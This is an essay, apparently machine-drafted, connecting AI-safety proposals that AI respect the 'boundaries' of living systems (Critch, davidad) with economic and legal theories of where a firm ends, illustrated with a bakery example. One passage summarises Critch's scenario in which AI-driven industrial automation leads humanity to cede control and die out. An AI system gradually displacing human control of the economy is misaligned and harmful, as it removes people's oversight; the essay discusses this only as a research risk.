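# Where a Firm Ends: Company Boundaries, Corporate Personhood and Limited Liability as Boundaries for AI to Respect

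## What a firm's boundary is and why AI safety researchers ask about it

A firm is a set of people and assets organized to produce something under common direction. Its boundary is whatever separates its inside from its outside and mainly controls the influence that passes between them. Economists look for that boundary to explain why some work happens inside companies and some on the market. Courts look for it to decide who has to pay when, for example, a delivery van hits a cyclist. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI systems should respect the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. If companies have boundaries of that kind, the proposal applies to them too.

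A bakery business might be split between two companies. One employs the bakers, owns the ovens and sells the bread. The other owns the building and rents it to the first, and one woman owns all the shares in both. Every morning four independent contractors deliver the bread to cafés in their own vans and charge by the round. Where does this firm end? Only the bakers are on the payroll. The owner would probably count the building as part of the business. A café manager whose croissants arrive late will ring the bakery, regardless of who owns the van.

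The difficulty is partly that "legal entity", "corporate group" and "firm" mean different things. A legal entity is an organization that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The baking company and the property company are separate legal entities, and together they form a corporate group, a set of legal entities under common ownership or control. The firm is the working arrangement that turns flour into delivered bread, and it need not match either the entities or the group. It plausibly includes the building, which the baking company doesn't own, and it may include the drivers, who aren't part of any company in the group.

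Limited liability gives the owner a good reason to keep the building in a separate company. Under this rule, owners lose at most what they invested when a company cannot pay its debts. If the baking company fails owing a flour mill £80,000, the mill can take the ovens and the cash in the till, but ordinarily not the building or the owner's house.

A formal criterion locates a firm's boundary by registration, ownership shares or contract wording. By this criterion, the bakery is two companies, and the drivers are outside both because their contracts call them independent. A functional criterion locates the boundary by who controls, depends on or is affected by an activity in practice. The answer then depends on whether the baking company sets the drivers' routes and hours, whether the drivers carry bread for anyone else, and whether the property company does anything except collect rent from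 the baking company. Formal criteria are predictable and easy to apply, but a lawyer can quickly change the result by filing papers. Functional criteria are harder to evade, but they require investigation, and two honest investigators may disagree.

An AI agent would face the same choice. Suppose a café uses one to manage its supplies and tells it to stay out of other companies' internal affairs. Whether the agent may message the drivers directly and pay them to change the order of their rounds would depend on which criterion it applies. It would be dealing with four independent traders under the formal criterion, but it might be rearranging the bakery's operations from outside under the functional one.

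### Critch's definition

The boundary proposal comes mainly from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) described a boundary as a generalized membrane, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and distinguished it from an arbitrary constraint or social norm. Critch gave six examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall around a local network, a sustained separation between social groups, and a national border. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces Critch's later shorthand, "approximate causal separation" of regions in a physical or abstract space, which can include cyberspace.

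*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, also by Critch (October 2022), gives the exact version. It defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which Critch calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

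The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens two other sets off from each other: once you know the blanket, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. Critch's blanket is approximate, because real membranes leak, and directed, because it has separate channels for action and perception. At each time t the definition splits the complete state of the world into four parts:

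- Vₜ, the viscera. For the baking company this might be the recipes, the accounts, the bakers' plans and the state of the ovens.
- Aₜ, the active boundary, which the viscera mostly control: bread on the counter, orders to the mill, outgoing payments.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls: incoming orders, flour at the back door, customers' money.
- Eₜ, the environment, which is everything else.

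Two quantities then measure the leaks.

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. Mut(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information under φ, the number of bits that learning Y adds to your knowledge of X when you already know Z. Agg combines the results for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration, the first line, is how much the environment helps you predict the system's next inner state and next action once you know its present inner state and boundary. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction, from the viscera to the world. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

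If someone outside the bakery tosses a fair coin every hour and cuts the power to the ovens when it lands heads, that is one bit of infiltration per hour. The coin determines whether the ovens will run in the next hour, which even complete knowledge of the company's inside and boundary wouldn't tell you. A rival who reads the order book through a hacked laptop and plans accordingly produces exfiltration. The choice of Agg matters because a single break-in counts in full if Agg is a maximum but almost vanishes if it is a yearly average.

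One could reasonably treat the electricity supply in this example as part of P, since a bakery takes in power much as it takes in flour. The power cut then comes in through P and infiltration drops to zero, though the bread is still unbaked. So the formula scores a boundary that somebody has already proposed, and people who disagree about what belongs in P will disagree about the score. The score also depends on φ. If every week in φ goes exactly like the last, there is nothing left to learn from the environment, and any boundary scores zero, however arbitrary. These choices may be fairly harmless for a cell, but most arguments about a company's boundary are about them.

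Low leakage isn't enough to make something a living system. A sealed tin of flour has a decent boundary but does nothing to maintain it. Critch adds a decision rule, a function from the present V, A and P to probabilities for the next V and A. The rule has to predict the system's behavior well, and that behavior has to keep the rule valid in future. Because the rule ignores the environment, it can predict perfectly only if infiltration is zero, which connects it to the requirement for low leakage. The system doesn't have to optimize anything, and Critch thinks many organisms merely get by. This makes the definition easier to apply to companies. The baking company seems to meet it, at least loosely, because it pays its rent, replaces broken locks and hires a new baker when one leaves.

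On this account, some boundary crossings are harmless. Critch gives the example of two paramecia that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens by its own decision rule, so neither violates the other. The case of a driver who lets himself in at 4 a.m. with a key from the baking company is similar.

### Why boundaries rather than preferences

AI alignment usually starts from what people want. Critch, as quoted in the compilation, aims instead "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". *«Boundaries», Part 3a* argues that strangers are more likely to agree on rules about boundaries than on anyone's idiosyncratic wishes, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to different observers. Critch also guesses that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries, but labels this as speculation that still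 needs a theorem.

The other argument is about bargaining. Standard utility theory defines a person's utility function only up to rescaling and shifting, so the function has no natural zero. The best-known bargaining solutions need one, called the "disagreement point", which is what each side gets if talks fail. Critch observes that this point is stable only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. Boundaries provide that protection, and so supply the zero that utility theory lacks. For most people the boundary is their home, where they can return if talks fail and be no worse off than before.

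The bargaining argument carries over to companies in part. The baking company can walk away from a bad offer because nobody is allowed to seize its ovens in revenge. Against its landlord, though, it has no separate home to go to, and since one woman owns both sides, it's doubtful that they bargain at all. The argument from agreement looks weaker, because a company often publishes its aims while its boundary is disputed in court. With a cell, by contrast, the membrane is easy to see and the preferences, if there are any, are hidden.

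### What davidad wants from boundaries

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, took up the idea as a way to tell a powerful AI what it must not do without first having to describe all of human values. His approach relies on the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". According to the compilation, this hypothesis holds that there is some set of human-understandable features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety very likely. Boundary violations were davidad's leading candidate for these features. The resulting morality is deliberately limited. An AI that followed it would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. Similarly, it would keep burglars out of the bakery but would not fix the bakery's bad bookkeeping.

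In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), a written exchange with the boundaries researcher Chris Lakin, davidad said the ultimate goal is to formalize injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. These injunctions also need a protocol for consent, because without one an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from operating on a willing patient.

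In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad described a boundary as a partition of a causal model, and piercing it as making that model predict worse than it otherwise would have. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, since hearing is a normal channel. Enclosing somebody's house in concrete probably does. Destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely doesn't, so davidad concluded that a safety specification also needs a few positive goals, such as clean water and sustenance. Advertising was the case davidad called a weak point.

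The proposal has since lost some momentum. davidad launched a program on mathematically guaranteed AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists davidad as technical advisor and Nora Ammann as director, with a focus on verification tools and cybersecurity. In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives an example of a specification: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Writing such a specification doesn't require locating anyone's boundary. davidad's outlook has also changed. In a recent *Dialogue* about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, davidad argues that frontier models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, and if so, a bare-minimum morality is less necessary.

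### Whether any of this covers companies

Neither Critch nor davidad defines a company's boundary in these writings, and none of the six standard examples is a company's boundary. Critch does call a workplace a kind of living system, made up of several people and their conventions. In its 2022 plan, Critch's start-up, Encultured AI, listed offices and private land among the boundaries that living creatures maintain, and held that principles for respecting boundaries could carry across "scales of organization". Critch came closest to a direct statement in 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, which includes healthy businesses in a list of things, from cells to civilizations, that have "flexible but functional boundaries". davidad agreed "to first order" with Lakin's proposal that the relevant boundaries were those of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals,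 and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". A reader added that property and the sovereignty of communities might have several possible boundaries, with the choice among them depending on culture and local law.

So this work leaves room for an extension to companies, but nobody in the group has worked it out. One problem is that an AI that respected every company's boundary would also respect the boundaries of companies whose automation could lead to human extinction. Critch's 2024 essay describes this danger without connecting it to company boundaries. Critch puts the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 percent, on top of a 35 percent chance of losing control early. In the essay, the likely route is that industries automate until they can sustain an economy without humans.

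### Five views and where they part

Economists, lawyers, organization theorists and philosophers have worked on the edges of firms for much longer, and they have arrived at five different pictures.

- The firm is a cheaper substitute for the market, and it ends where hiring drivers by the round costs the bakery no more than employing them.
- The firm is the set of assets that one owner controls, which puts the ovens and the building inside together and leaves the drivers' vans outside.
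- A company is a pool of assets that the law sets apart for its own creditors (lawyers call part of this entity shielding), so the bakery is two pools with a wall between them.
- The firm is an organization that maintains its own boundary by continually making decisions that build on its earlier decisions, much as a cell rebuilds its membrane.
- The firm can be an agent in its own right, a group agent, with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of any person in it.

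These views conflict on practical matters. If the bakery is an agent, perhaps a person or an AI can wrong the bakery itself; if it is a pool of assets, they can wrong only its owner, staff, creditors and customers. The owner can move a legal boundary at will by registering a third company for the ovens, but this would not move a boundary based on actual control. A firm may have one true boundary, or separate ones for debts, competition law and employment. It is also unclear whether a company needs people, or whether the bakery would still be a firm with a boundary to respect if software took over the baking, buying and bookkeeping. Whoever writes rules for AI has to choose between the boundary in the companies register, which a machine can quickly look up, and the boundary that reflects how the bakery actually operates, which it would have to infer.

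## The view that the firm is a cheaper substitute for the market

The bakery's owner could in principle run her business without employing anyone. She could buy an hour of kneading from one person, an hour of oven time from another and some slicing from a third, then compare prices again the next morning. Textbook economics in the 1930s described production in roughly this way. When labor or materials become worth more in one use, their price there rises, and they move. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, objected that this doesn't describe the inside of a company, where a worker goes from one department to another because a manager orders it. He asked why anyone gives orders if prices coordinate production so well.

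### Coase's argument

Coase answers that using the market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm reduces them by replacing many contracts with one, in which a worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within stated limits. Such a contract is most useful when the buyer needs somebody for a long time and can't predict the details of the work. A bakery owner, for example, knows in January that she will want baking done in June, but not whether she will want rye or croissants, and the baker may not mind which.

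That raises the opposite question of why one big firm doesn't carry on all production. Coase suggested three reasons. Each extra transaction may cost more to organize than the last, managers with more to direct make worse use of it, and a large firm may have to pay more for people who like working in small ones. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it. In symbols, if c(n) is the cost of organizing the nth transaction inside, growth stops where

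c(n) = min(cost of using the market, cost of organizing it in another firm).

Suppose that finding, haggling with and checking on a contractor costs the bakery £8 per delivery round, on top of the driving. Organizing the first round with an employed driver costs £3, the second £5, the third £8 and the fourth £12, because by then the owner is spending her mornings on rotas. She will employ drivers for the first two rounds, be indifferent about the third, and hire a contractor for the fourth.

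Coase's puzzle is why the bakery and the flour mill don't merge, when they could probably arrange flour deliveries more cheaply under one management than by trading. To bring flour sales in-house, the bakery would have to run the whole mill, and it would probably run it worse than the miller does. The merger pays only if the loss from worse management is smaller than the saving on deliveries.

Frank Knight, an economist of the same period, argued instead that some people bear the risk of a venture and guarantee others a wage, and in return get to direct them. Coase replied that the guarantee can't explain why employers direct workers, because buyers routinely guarantee contractors a fixed sum without directing them.

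On this account a firm's boundary is real but easily moved. A sales tax applies to trade between firms but not to the same work done inside one, so it makes firms larger even though the work is unchanged. Coase also admitted that no hard line separates a firm from a market relationship, since one party can direct the other to a greater or lesser degree. He compared the problem to the legal question of who counts as a servant. If the baking company sets its drivers' routes and hours, they are partly inside the firm, however their contracts describe them.

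### Williamson's variables and the hold-up problem

An obvious weakness of the theory is that an economist can always say, of any activity inside a firm, that the market would have cost more. Oliver Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, quoted a critic's complaint that suitably chosen transaction costs can rationalize almost anything. He tried to answer it by naming three features of a transaction that an observer could check in advance. These were uncertainty, how often the transaction recurs, and how far it requires durable investments that are worth little outside the deal. Economists call the last feature asset specificity, and Williamson thought it was probably the most important.

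It matters because of hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made such an investment. Suppose the bakery asks a driver to fit his van with racks that take only its own trays. The racks cost £20,000 and would sell for £2,000 secondhand. A year's driving costs him another £30,000 in fuel and in earnings he gives up elsewhere. The bakery promises him £55,000 for the service, which is worth £65,000 to it. The driver gains £5,000 and the bakery gains £10,000.

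Once the racks are in, the bakery announces that it can pay only £40,000. The driver would lose £18,000 if he quit and sold the racks, but £10,000 if he stayed, so he stays. He would stay for anything over £32,000, which covers his driving costs and the resale value of the racks. The driver can also take advantage of the bakery. If no other van can carry its trays, he can wait until the week before Christmas and ask for nearly £65,000.

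A driver who expects this won't buy the racks, and the £15,000 joint gain is lost. The bakery could instead buy the van and racks and employ a driver. Owning the van would give it what economists call residual control rights, which let it decide every use of the van that no contract or law has settled. If the driver quit, the bakery would keep the racks.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because the parties can't write a contract that sets a price for every event they fail to foresee and have a court enforce it. Williamson saw three options in that case: give up the deal, bring the work inside one firm, or keep trading under a contract with extra arrangements, such as an arbitrator who can fill gaps as they appear. The bakery therefore has more choices than employing the driver or hiring him on the open market.

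Frequency is less straightforward. A special arrangement costs money to set up, so it makes more sense for a daily delivery than for a single wedding cake. But Peter Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, points out that economists use the word "frequency" in at least three senses, not all compatible. Trading repeatedly also gives both parties a reputation for fair dealing to protect, which may make common ownership unnecessary. For example, a bakery that cheats one driver may struggle to find another who will buy racks.

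In a Nobel lecture thirty years later, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) summarized the prediction that markets usually handle generic assets well, and that the advantage shifts toward a single hierarchy as buyer and seller come to depend on each other and as disturbances grow larger. Evidence could contradict this prediction. It also implies that a firm's boundary falls where mutual dependence is strong, which is at least the kind of thing Critch's definition of a boundary is meant to pick out.

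### The claim that a firm is only contracts

Coase took for granted that an employer has authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied this in their 1972 paper, *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*. They argued that an employer can tell a worker to type one letter rather than file another, just as a shopper can tell a grocer to hand over tuna rather than bread. In either case, the remedy for a refusal is to stop dealing with the other person or sue. On this view, managers continuously renegotiate with workers rather than command them.

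Alchian and Demsetz argued that firms exist because of team production. When two men lift a heavy crate into a truck, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each one lifted, so each is tempted to slack. The team does better if somebody watches. The watcher may slack too, so they should keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. The watcher also needs the right to change any member's contract without renegotiating the others, and the right to sell all of these rights to someone else. The person who holds these rights is the firm's owner.

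The grocer comparison is weaker than it seems because the law attaches duties to employment that ordinary trade lacks. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* cites the economist Scott Masten's argument that employees owe their employer loyalty and must disclose relevant information. A grocer doesn't have to tell a customer that the shop across the road is cheaper. So even someone who looks only at contracts can find a difference in kind between the bakers and the flour mill.

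Michael Jensen and William Meckling went further in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They thought team production was too narrow an explanation, because problems of monitoring arise with suppliers, customers and lenders as well as workers. They defined most organizations as legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. A private corporation is distinguished by divisible claims to its leftover income, which holders can generally sell without asking the other parties. Jensen and Meckling concluded that it makes "little or no sense" to sort things into those inside a firm and those outside it. Even a sale doesn't completely separate bread from the firm that made it, since a customer who finds a stone in the loaf still has a claim. They compared a firm's behavior to a market's, and observed that people seldom mistake the wheat market for a person with intentions.

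If they are right, the boundary proposal needs no special rule for companies. A rival who hacks the bakery's laptop wrongs the owner, whose profits fall, and perhaps the cafés that placed their orders in confidence, but crosses no boundary beyond theirs. Before paying the drivers to change the order of their rounds, the café's AI agent would have to check whether they have promised the bakery a particular order. If so, it would be paying them to break a promise; otherwise, it would be making an offer to four traders.

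This would make the AI's task easier in some ways, since contracts are often written down. But Jensen and Meckling apply the same definition to universities, cities and states, so anyone who accepts it as a reason to ignore the edges of firms should also doubt national borders, one of Critch's standard examples. A firm made of contracts can also still have an edge. A cell consists of chemical reactions, and more of them connect its parts to one another than to the fluid outside. The bakery's contracts could cluster in the same way, and we would have to measure them to find out. Jensen and Meckling conceded that their definition has little substantive content.

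David Gindis, in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, also traces the definition to American political arguments of the early 1970s about corporate responsibility and regulation. An invitation to give a deliberately controversial lecture, in the spirit of Milton Friedman's defense of profit, prompted Jensen and Meckling's paper. Its message to business was that costs placed on a corporation always fall on individuals, particularly stockholders. According to Gindis, economists who study the boundaries of firms cited the definition but made little use of it, while law schools built on it. The definition may still be true, but its wide circulation isn't evidence that economists found firms to have no boundaries.

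### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades the standard example of hold-up was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Alchian described in 1978 in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. The exclusive contract protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for GM's models. Then demand for closed cars grew far faster than expected. In their account, GM came to find the price intolerable, and Fisher refused to put body plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM solved the problem by buying the rest of Fisher in 1926.

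Three studies published in 2000 used historical records to dispute nearly every part of this account. Coase pointed out that GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919 and that the Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM, which makes serious conflict between the two companies seem unlikely. He also found that Fisher had generally built its new plants close to GM's. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber called the story a fable. They argued that the two companies trusted each other and that GM merged with Fisher to coordinate production more closely and secure the brothers' services. Robert Freeland also stressed that GM wanted to keep the brothers, but he argued that the merger increased the danger of hold-up because GM now depended even more on a few people who could threaten to leave.

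Benjamin Klein replied the same year that there had been a hold-up, but explained it differently. Klein argued that the contract worked until demand grew so much that the prospect of future business no longer kept the two sides from taking advantage of each other. Fisher could then use the terms meant to protect it from GM as leverage over GM. Klein stressed Fisher's reluctance to finance a body plant at Flint, Michigan, for GM's Buick division.

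The critics seem to be right about the original story, especially about plant locations. Klein's revised version is harder to refute, partly because it requires only a dispute over one important plant rather than a general refusal to cooperate. Even if it is right, it explains only one merger. The logic of hold-up doesn't depend on this favorite example, but anyone who thinks that hold-up usually explains where firms end needs evidence from more cases.

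The case also shows that a firm's boundary can be hard to date. In 1923 Fisher was a separate legal entity, but GM controlled it through a majority of the shares, and GM's managers worked with the Fisher brothers as colleagues. Fisher was inside GM from 1919 if the test is majority ownership, but only from 1926 if the test is legal registration.

### What integrated plants ship to one another

If firms replace markets mainly to avoid haggling over parts, a company that owns two successive stages of production should send a lot of goods from one to the other. Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson tested this in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014). They combined ownership records for American plants with the Commodity Flow Survey, a government survey that records the value and destination of a sample of individual shipments. They picked out plants whose owner also had a plant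 further down the same production chain. They counted a shipment as internal if it went to a ZIP code where the same firm had such a downstream plant, a method that tends to overcount internal shipments.

About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their own firm's downstream plants. At the median plant, internal shipments made up less than 0.1 percent of the total value shipped. This would be like a company owning both a mill and a bakery, but selling the mill's flour to outside buyers and getting the bakery's flour from other suppliers.

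Atalay and colleagues proposed that common ownership serves mainly to share intangible inputs, such as management skill and knowledge of customers. They found that a plant that changes hands starts to resemble its new owner's other plants, for instance in what it makes and where it ships. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a new owner might impose its habits whether or not they help. Their findings do more damage to the simple picture of a firm as a substitute for buying parts than to Coase's own version, which can survive because managers may be saving on transactions in advice and supervision that a freight survey doesn't record.

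In a second study, *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019), the same three economists and Mary Jialin Li used shipments from tens of thousands of American establishments to estimate how much ownership matters when goods do move. They started with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two places from their distance and the size of supply and demand at each end, and added the number of establishments that the sender's firm had in the destination ZIP code. One extra establishment in the sender's production chain raised shipments there by the same amount as a 40 percent cut in distance, such as from 500 miles to 300. The effect was larger for differentiated goods, for distant destinations and for industries that rely heavily on information technology.

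The two findings are compatible. Most shipments leave the firm because most possible buyers are outside it, yet a given buyer receives noticeably more if it belongs to the sender's firm. Some of the gap may arise because firms acquire plants in places where they already had reasons to ship. Still, the firm's border is equivalent to hundreds of extra miles of road, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distinguishing inside from outside makes no sense. But because most shipments cross that border, an AI system that tried to find firms by tracking deliveries alone would miss many that own both ends of a production chain.

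### Whether AI agents make firms larger or smaller

In a footnote on the telephone, Coase observed that most inventions cut both the cost of organizing and the cost of using the market. If the telephone cuts the cost of dealing with contractors more than the cost of supervising employees, firms shrink. If it does the opposite, they grow. It is similarly unclear whether AI agents will make firms larger or smaller, since an agent that can negotiate with a hundred suppliers can presumably also supervise a hundred departments.

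Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh (2025) present the case for larger firms in their survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*. They observe that many of the usual limits on a firm's growth come from people, who communicate slowly and often dislike work. Software agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers could in principle train them not to shirk. The chapter also describes a model that Koh built with Jun Chen and Matthew Elliott, in which firms combine or split up their capabilities. As AI makes it cheaper to keep unrelated capabilities in one firm, and as different markets come to need similar capabilities, the modeled economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. However, the chapter also warns that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent is optimizing. This weakens the point about shirking, because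 a firm that can't trust its agents still has to pay to monitor them.

In *The Headless Firm* (2026), Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek predict smaller firms, at least in some industries. They divide the cost of coordinating outside suppliers into connecting them, checking their work and governing the whole. Linking every supplier to every other takes 45 links for ten suppliers and 4,950 for a hundred. With a shared protocol, a common standard for exchanging requests and results, a hundred suppliers need only a hundred links because each connects once. The cost of checking remains. In their model, loose networks of specialists have the advantage if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers who worked on it. If one supplier's errors spoil the work of the next, checking costs rise and large firms regain the advantage. Klein and Wieczorek limit the forecast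 to fields where knowledge changes fast, standards are feasible and customers can switch systems cheaply, and they concede that AI also lowers costs inside firms. Both founded a company that sells infrastructure for such networks.

Cheap connections may not be enough to move work out of a firm if somebody has to answer for the result. In *Going Headless?* (2026), Muhammad Zia Hydari and Farooq Muzaffar argue that accountants, lawyers and hospitals used to buy specialized AI products whole because assembling the parts themselves cost too much, and that a general-purpose agent now does the assembly cheaply. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), their longer paper, explains why these products won't be split up completely. It distinguishes the boundary where a user's request enters a system from the boundary within which somebody keeps the evidence, signs off and takes responsibility. For example, an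 auditing company can let a client's agent call its invoice-reading software directly while its own auditors keep control of the audit opinion. Responsibility for that opinion is difficult to transfer, even if contracting for the opinion has become easy.

All four works offer models or arguments, and none measures whether companies that adopt AI agents have grown or shrunk. The closest evidence is the border study's finding that ownership matters more in industries that use a lot of information technology, which is not what one would expect if computers had simply made markets cheaper. But the shipments it studied took place long before AI agents existed. Klein and Wieczorek offer two testable predictions: in a mature network, adding another supplier should cost about the same each time, and total coordination cost per task should stay stable as the network grows.

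For Coase, a firm's size depends on how many transactions it organizes, not how many people it employs. A bakery that replaces its bookkeeper and rota manager with software has fewer employees but organizes as many transactions as before. If it then uses the software to run its own delivery rounds, it has grown. The café's purchasing agent could shrink the bakery by making it nearly free to book each driver separately, which might leave the bakery with no reason to organize deliveries at all. An AI told to respect the firm's boundary could therefore move that boundary through ordinary, voluntary purchases.

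## The view that the firm is the assets one owner controls

One of Williamson's remedies for hold-up was to bring both sides into one firm. But a driver who wants more money in the week before Christmas will still want it after the bakery has bought his van and put him on the payroll. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart objected that earlier theories never explained why a self-interested trading partner would behave better as a self-interested employee. They answered that the driver still wants the same things, but the bakery now controls the van.

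Grossman and Hart also sharpened Coase's puzzle about firm size. Suppose the bakery buys the mill, keeps the miller on as manager, pays the same price for flour as before, lets him keep all of the mill's profit, and steps in only when that helps. The merged business could apparently never do worse than the two separate ones, so why doesn't one firm own everything? Coase answered that managers become overstretched, but this didn't convince Grossman and Hart, because an owner can always hire another manager.

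### Incomplete contracts and residual control rights

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the parties' duties in every situation that may arise. Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no clause about a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. In another of their examples, a power station sits beside a coal mine. Coal can contain too many impurities for a contract to cover each one. If the coal turns out to be full of ash, a power company that owns the mine can order digging in a cleaner seam, while a mining company that owns the station can order changes to the boiler.

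Decisions like these fall under residual control rights, which Grossman and Hart distinguish from the specific rights listed in a contract and treat as the same thing as ownership. They define a firm as the assets it owns or controls, and make no distinction between owning and controlling. They acknowledge that ownership is never absolute. For example, a firm may need a bank's agreement to sell a machine it has borrowed against.

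This definition does not depend on whether workers are called employees. An insurance company may sell through employees or independent agents, and for Grossman and Hart the difference that matters is who owns the client list. If the company owned the list and the agents' other important assets, Grossman and Hart would consider it just as integrated as a company with a salaried sales force. Similarly, the bakery's drivers are outside the firm because they own their vans, whereas Coase would have asked whether the bakery tells them which route to take.

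The size puzzle now has an answer. The bakery can't credibly promise the miller that it will step in only when that helps. The promise would have to list the cases in which the bakery may step in, but residual rights cover the cases nobody listed. The miller knows this, so he puts less effort into a mill he no longer controls.

### The model and a worked example

Grossman and Hart's model has two dates. At the start, two managers sign a contract that can settle only who owns which asset, along with a payment between them. Each then makes an investment that no court could verify, such as the effort of setting up a well-run business. Later the circumstances become clear, and the two can bargain over what to do. They always reach the efficient decision, because bargaining costs nothing and both know all the facts. They split the gain from agreeing equally, so each manager receives

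own fallback + ½ × (joint value − both fallbacks),

where a fallback is what a manager would get if the talks failed. Ownership affects the fallbacks, because the owner of an asset can still use it without the other person's consent.

Suppose the bakery's owner, A, and a pastry cook, B, want to make croissants with a dough-rolling machine. All amounts are in thousands of pounds. A can invest 60 in learning to run a croissant business around the machine, which raises the joint surplus by 100. B can invest 30 to develop recipes for it, which raises the surplus by 50. If A had the machine, she could earn 40 from her investment by working with a different cook. If B had it, he could earn 20 from his by working with a different bakery. Neither investment is worth anything outside the partnership without the machine.

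If A owns the machine, she can expect 40 + ½ × (100 − 40) = 70 from her investment. That is more than the 60 it costs, so she invests. B can expect ½ × 50 = 25 from his, which is less than the 30 it costs, so he doesn't. The net gain is 100 − 60 = 40.

If B owns the machine, A can expect only 50 and doesn't invest. B can expect 20 + ½ × (50 − 20) = 35, so he invests, and the net gain is 50 − 30 = 20. Both investing would yield 60, but neither form of ownership leads both to invest, and a contract requiring it would be useless because no court could check whether they had. A should therefore own the machine. The firm's boundary depends on who owns the machine, so the machine belongs to A's business and B comes in to work on it, whatever he is called in his contract.

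The talks never fail in this model, but the outcome depends on what would happen if they did. If A could earn only 10 outside instead of 40, then even as owner she would expect 55 and wouldn't invest. B should then own the machine, even though A's investment is still more valuable. Predicting the boundary therefore requires knowing what the machine would be worth in deals that nobody makes, which is hard to measure.

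If A and B share the machine and each can veto its use, the result is worse still. Neither has a fallback, so A expects 50, B expects 25, and nobody invests. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and John Moore (1990) proved more generally that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. This holds when people invest in their own skills. If they jointly build something to sell, joint ownership may be better, because a sole owner would keep all the proceeds and the other person would have no reason to work on it.

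### How owning things gives control over people

Hart and Moore extended the model to employees, who own none of the assets they work with. They also defined ownership more narrowly, as only the right to exclude others from using the asset. An owner can decide, for example, who may enter a building or read a client list.

Their main example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who pays for gourmet cruises. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anybody else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's and the tycoon's consent. A three-way split would give him only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, because others are easy to hire. He splits the 240 with the tycoon and gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

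The tycoon in this version makes no investment, but he should own the yacht if the skipper also has something worth learning, because nobody's skill is worth anything without the tycoon. The example also explains why a worker tries to please the person who owns his tools. An employer who dislikes one baker can dismiss him and keep the ovens and the other bakers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole bakery.

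The yacht's hull and galley are useless without each other. If the skipper owned one and the chef owned the other, the tycoon would have to bargain with both. Hart and Moore conclude that one person should own assets that are useless apart. This probably applies to the bakery's ovens and its building, if moving the ovens would be very expensive. Two companies own them, but one woman controls both, so by the test of control they are in one firm. If she sold the property company to a stranger, the firm would shrink, although the baking company's entry in the companies register would not change.

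### Truck drivers and on-board computers

The theory predicts that ownership should change when contracts can cover more. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard tested this on American trucking in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004). A driver who owns the truck has good reason to look after it because he bears the loss if it wears out, whereas a company driver may race along the highway and spend the time saved on a long break. However, an owner-driver can refuse the return load that the dispatcher has found and drive off. A company driver who quits far from home, Baker and Hubbard point out, has to find his own way back.

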